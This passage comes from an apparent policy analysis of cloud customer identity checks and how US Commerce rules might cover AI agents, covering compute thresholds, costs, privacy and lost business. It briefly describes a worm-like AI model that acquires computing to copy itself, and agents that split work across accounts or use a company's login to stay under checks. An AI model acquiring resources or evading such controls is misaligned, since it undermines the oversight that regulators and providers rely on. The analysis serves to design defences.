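Commerce could also base the rules on how much computing a customer uses. Egan and Heim proposed thorough checks only for customers who use enough to train the most advanced AI models. They suggested setting the first threshold at about the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated 50 million dollars. Providers would verify the identity of any company above the threshold and of its directors and owners, ask in general terms what the computing was for, watch for changes in use and report high-risk customers to the government. For customers below the threshold, providers would only track the amount of computing used, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.

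Size has an advantage over any declaration because a provider can measure it without trusting the customer. Providers already bill by chip type and hour, and can convert those figures into a total number of operations. The scheme would also burden very few firms. But it would not affect Marram, whose agent would take about 2,000 years to spend 50 million dollars at 1,500 pounds a month. It also would not affect most agents that scan networks or send fraudulent messages, which need little computing. Egan and Heim acknowledge that less advanced models can also help attackers, and they leave those models to other safeguards.

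They did consider agents in a footnote, which describes an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to obtain more computing for itself, perhaps to make copies. They proposed checking that whoever obtains computing is a legitimate legal entity. This would stop a program with nobody behind it, but not one that used a real company's login, as Marram's agent does. A worm on many small servers might also stay below the threshold.

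Splitting work across accounts to stay under the threshold is a larger problem with agents than with the customers Egan and Heim had in mind. They expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it, and companies training large models want their chips connected in one place. Web servers and phishing campaigns are easy to divide, and an agent can open the extra accounts itself. Providers could share information to find the linked accounts, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

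Egan and Heim also suggested combining light checks on every cloud customer, under Order 13984, with full checks only on those above the threshold. Commerce could place the agent measures in a middle tier, based on what the customer does. For example, a provider could ask for a named person when a customer opens its third account in a month or triples its spending in a week. Marram's websites would prompt no questions for most of the year.

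### Cost, privacy and lost business

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the 2024 proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million, spread over 25 to 1,837 firms. That averages about $10,800 a firm at the low end and $93,500 at the high end. The range is wide because the bureau could not tell how many resellers the rule would affect. It assumed that an employee would need 20 minutes, on average, to identify a customer, verify the details and record them.

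A question on a form would add seconds to the 20-minute check. A ten-minute call to confirm a named person would lengthen it by half, and repeating the call monthly would take two hours a year, six times as long as the original check. Automatic prompts on a phone would take far less time. Credentials would require the most work at the beginning, when each provider had to build software to check them, and this would be hardest for small firms. The bureau refused to exempt small firms from the proposal because attackers could use those firms too.

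SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, estimated that the proposal would cost 2.5 billion dollars a year, almost 15 times the bureau's highest estimate. It took the share of revenue that American banks spent on customer checks in 2019, about 5 percent, and applied it to the revenue of American cloud infrastructure companies. This probably overstates the cost, because banks must also monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the Treasury, which the proposal's identity checks would not require of cloud companies. SIIA argues more convincingly that the burden would be heaviest for small and medium-sized providers without a compliance department.

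In 2021, commenters asked Commerce to respect European and Californian data protection law. The additions would raise new privacy questions, since a credential could reveal a company's budget and plans, and a named person may be an employee who never chose to appear in an American provider's files. The identifier is the most sensitive addition because using one code across many providers would help investigators but also let others track a company's agent across the internet. Letting only investigators see which company the code belongs to would reduce this risk, though a data breach could still expose the link.

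SIIA also argued that continuous logging of customers' internet addresses would break the law against recording communications data without a court order. That law has exceptions for providers protecting their services and for users who consent, so the argument might not succeed. A duty to log an agent's identifier with every request would be open to the same challenge.

Foreign customers might leave. Some 2021 commenters warned that the Secretary's special measures would drive business to companies abroad, and SIIA made the same point about the identity checks. Agents could make leaving easier. Marram's agent moved three websites between providers in March, and it could move them to a European company if the owners grew tired of answering US providers' questions. SIIA expected attackers to leave too, and warned that foreign providers might have less experience detecting attacks and working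 with the US government. Commerce might still count the attackers' departure as a partial success, because they would lose their US internet addresses.

SIIA expected determined attackers to stay and use false identities, which could send investigators after the wrong people and lead to more identity theft. It cited a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which found it unclear at best whether the identity checks would be useful. It wanted Commerce to require good practices against abuse instead, similar to the proposal's deterrence program.

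Commerce could make the additions part of that program without making them compulsory. The bureau asked which security practices should exempt a provider from the identity checks, and Commerce could include accepting delegation credentials or confirming a named person for agent-run accounts. Providers would then have a reason to build the tools while the standards were still changing. Chan and colleagues give the example of HTTPS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, which became normal without central enforcement because browser makers and search engines pushed for it.
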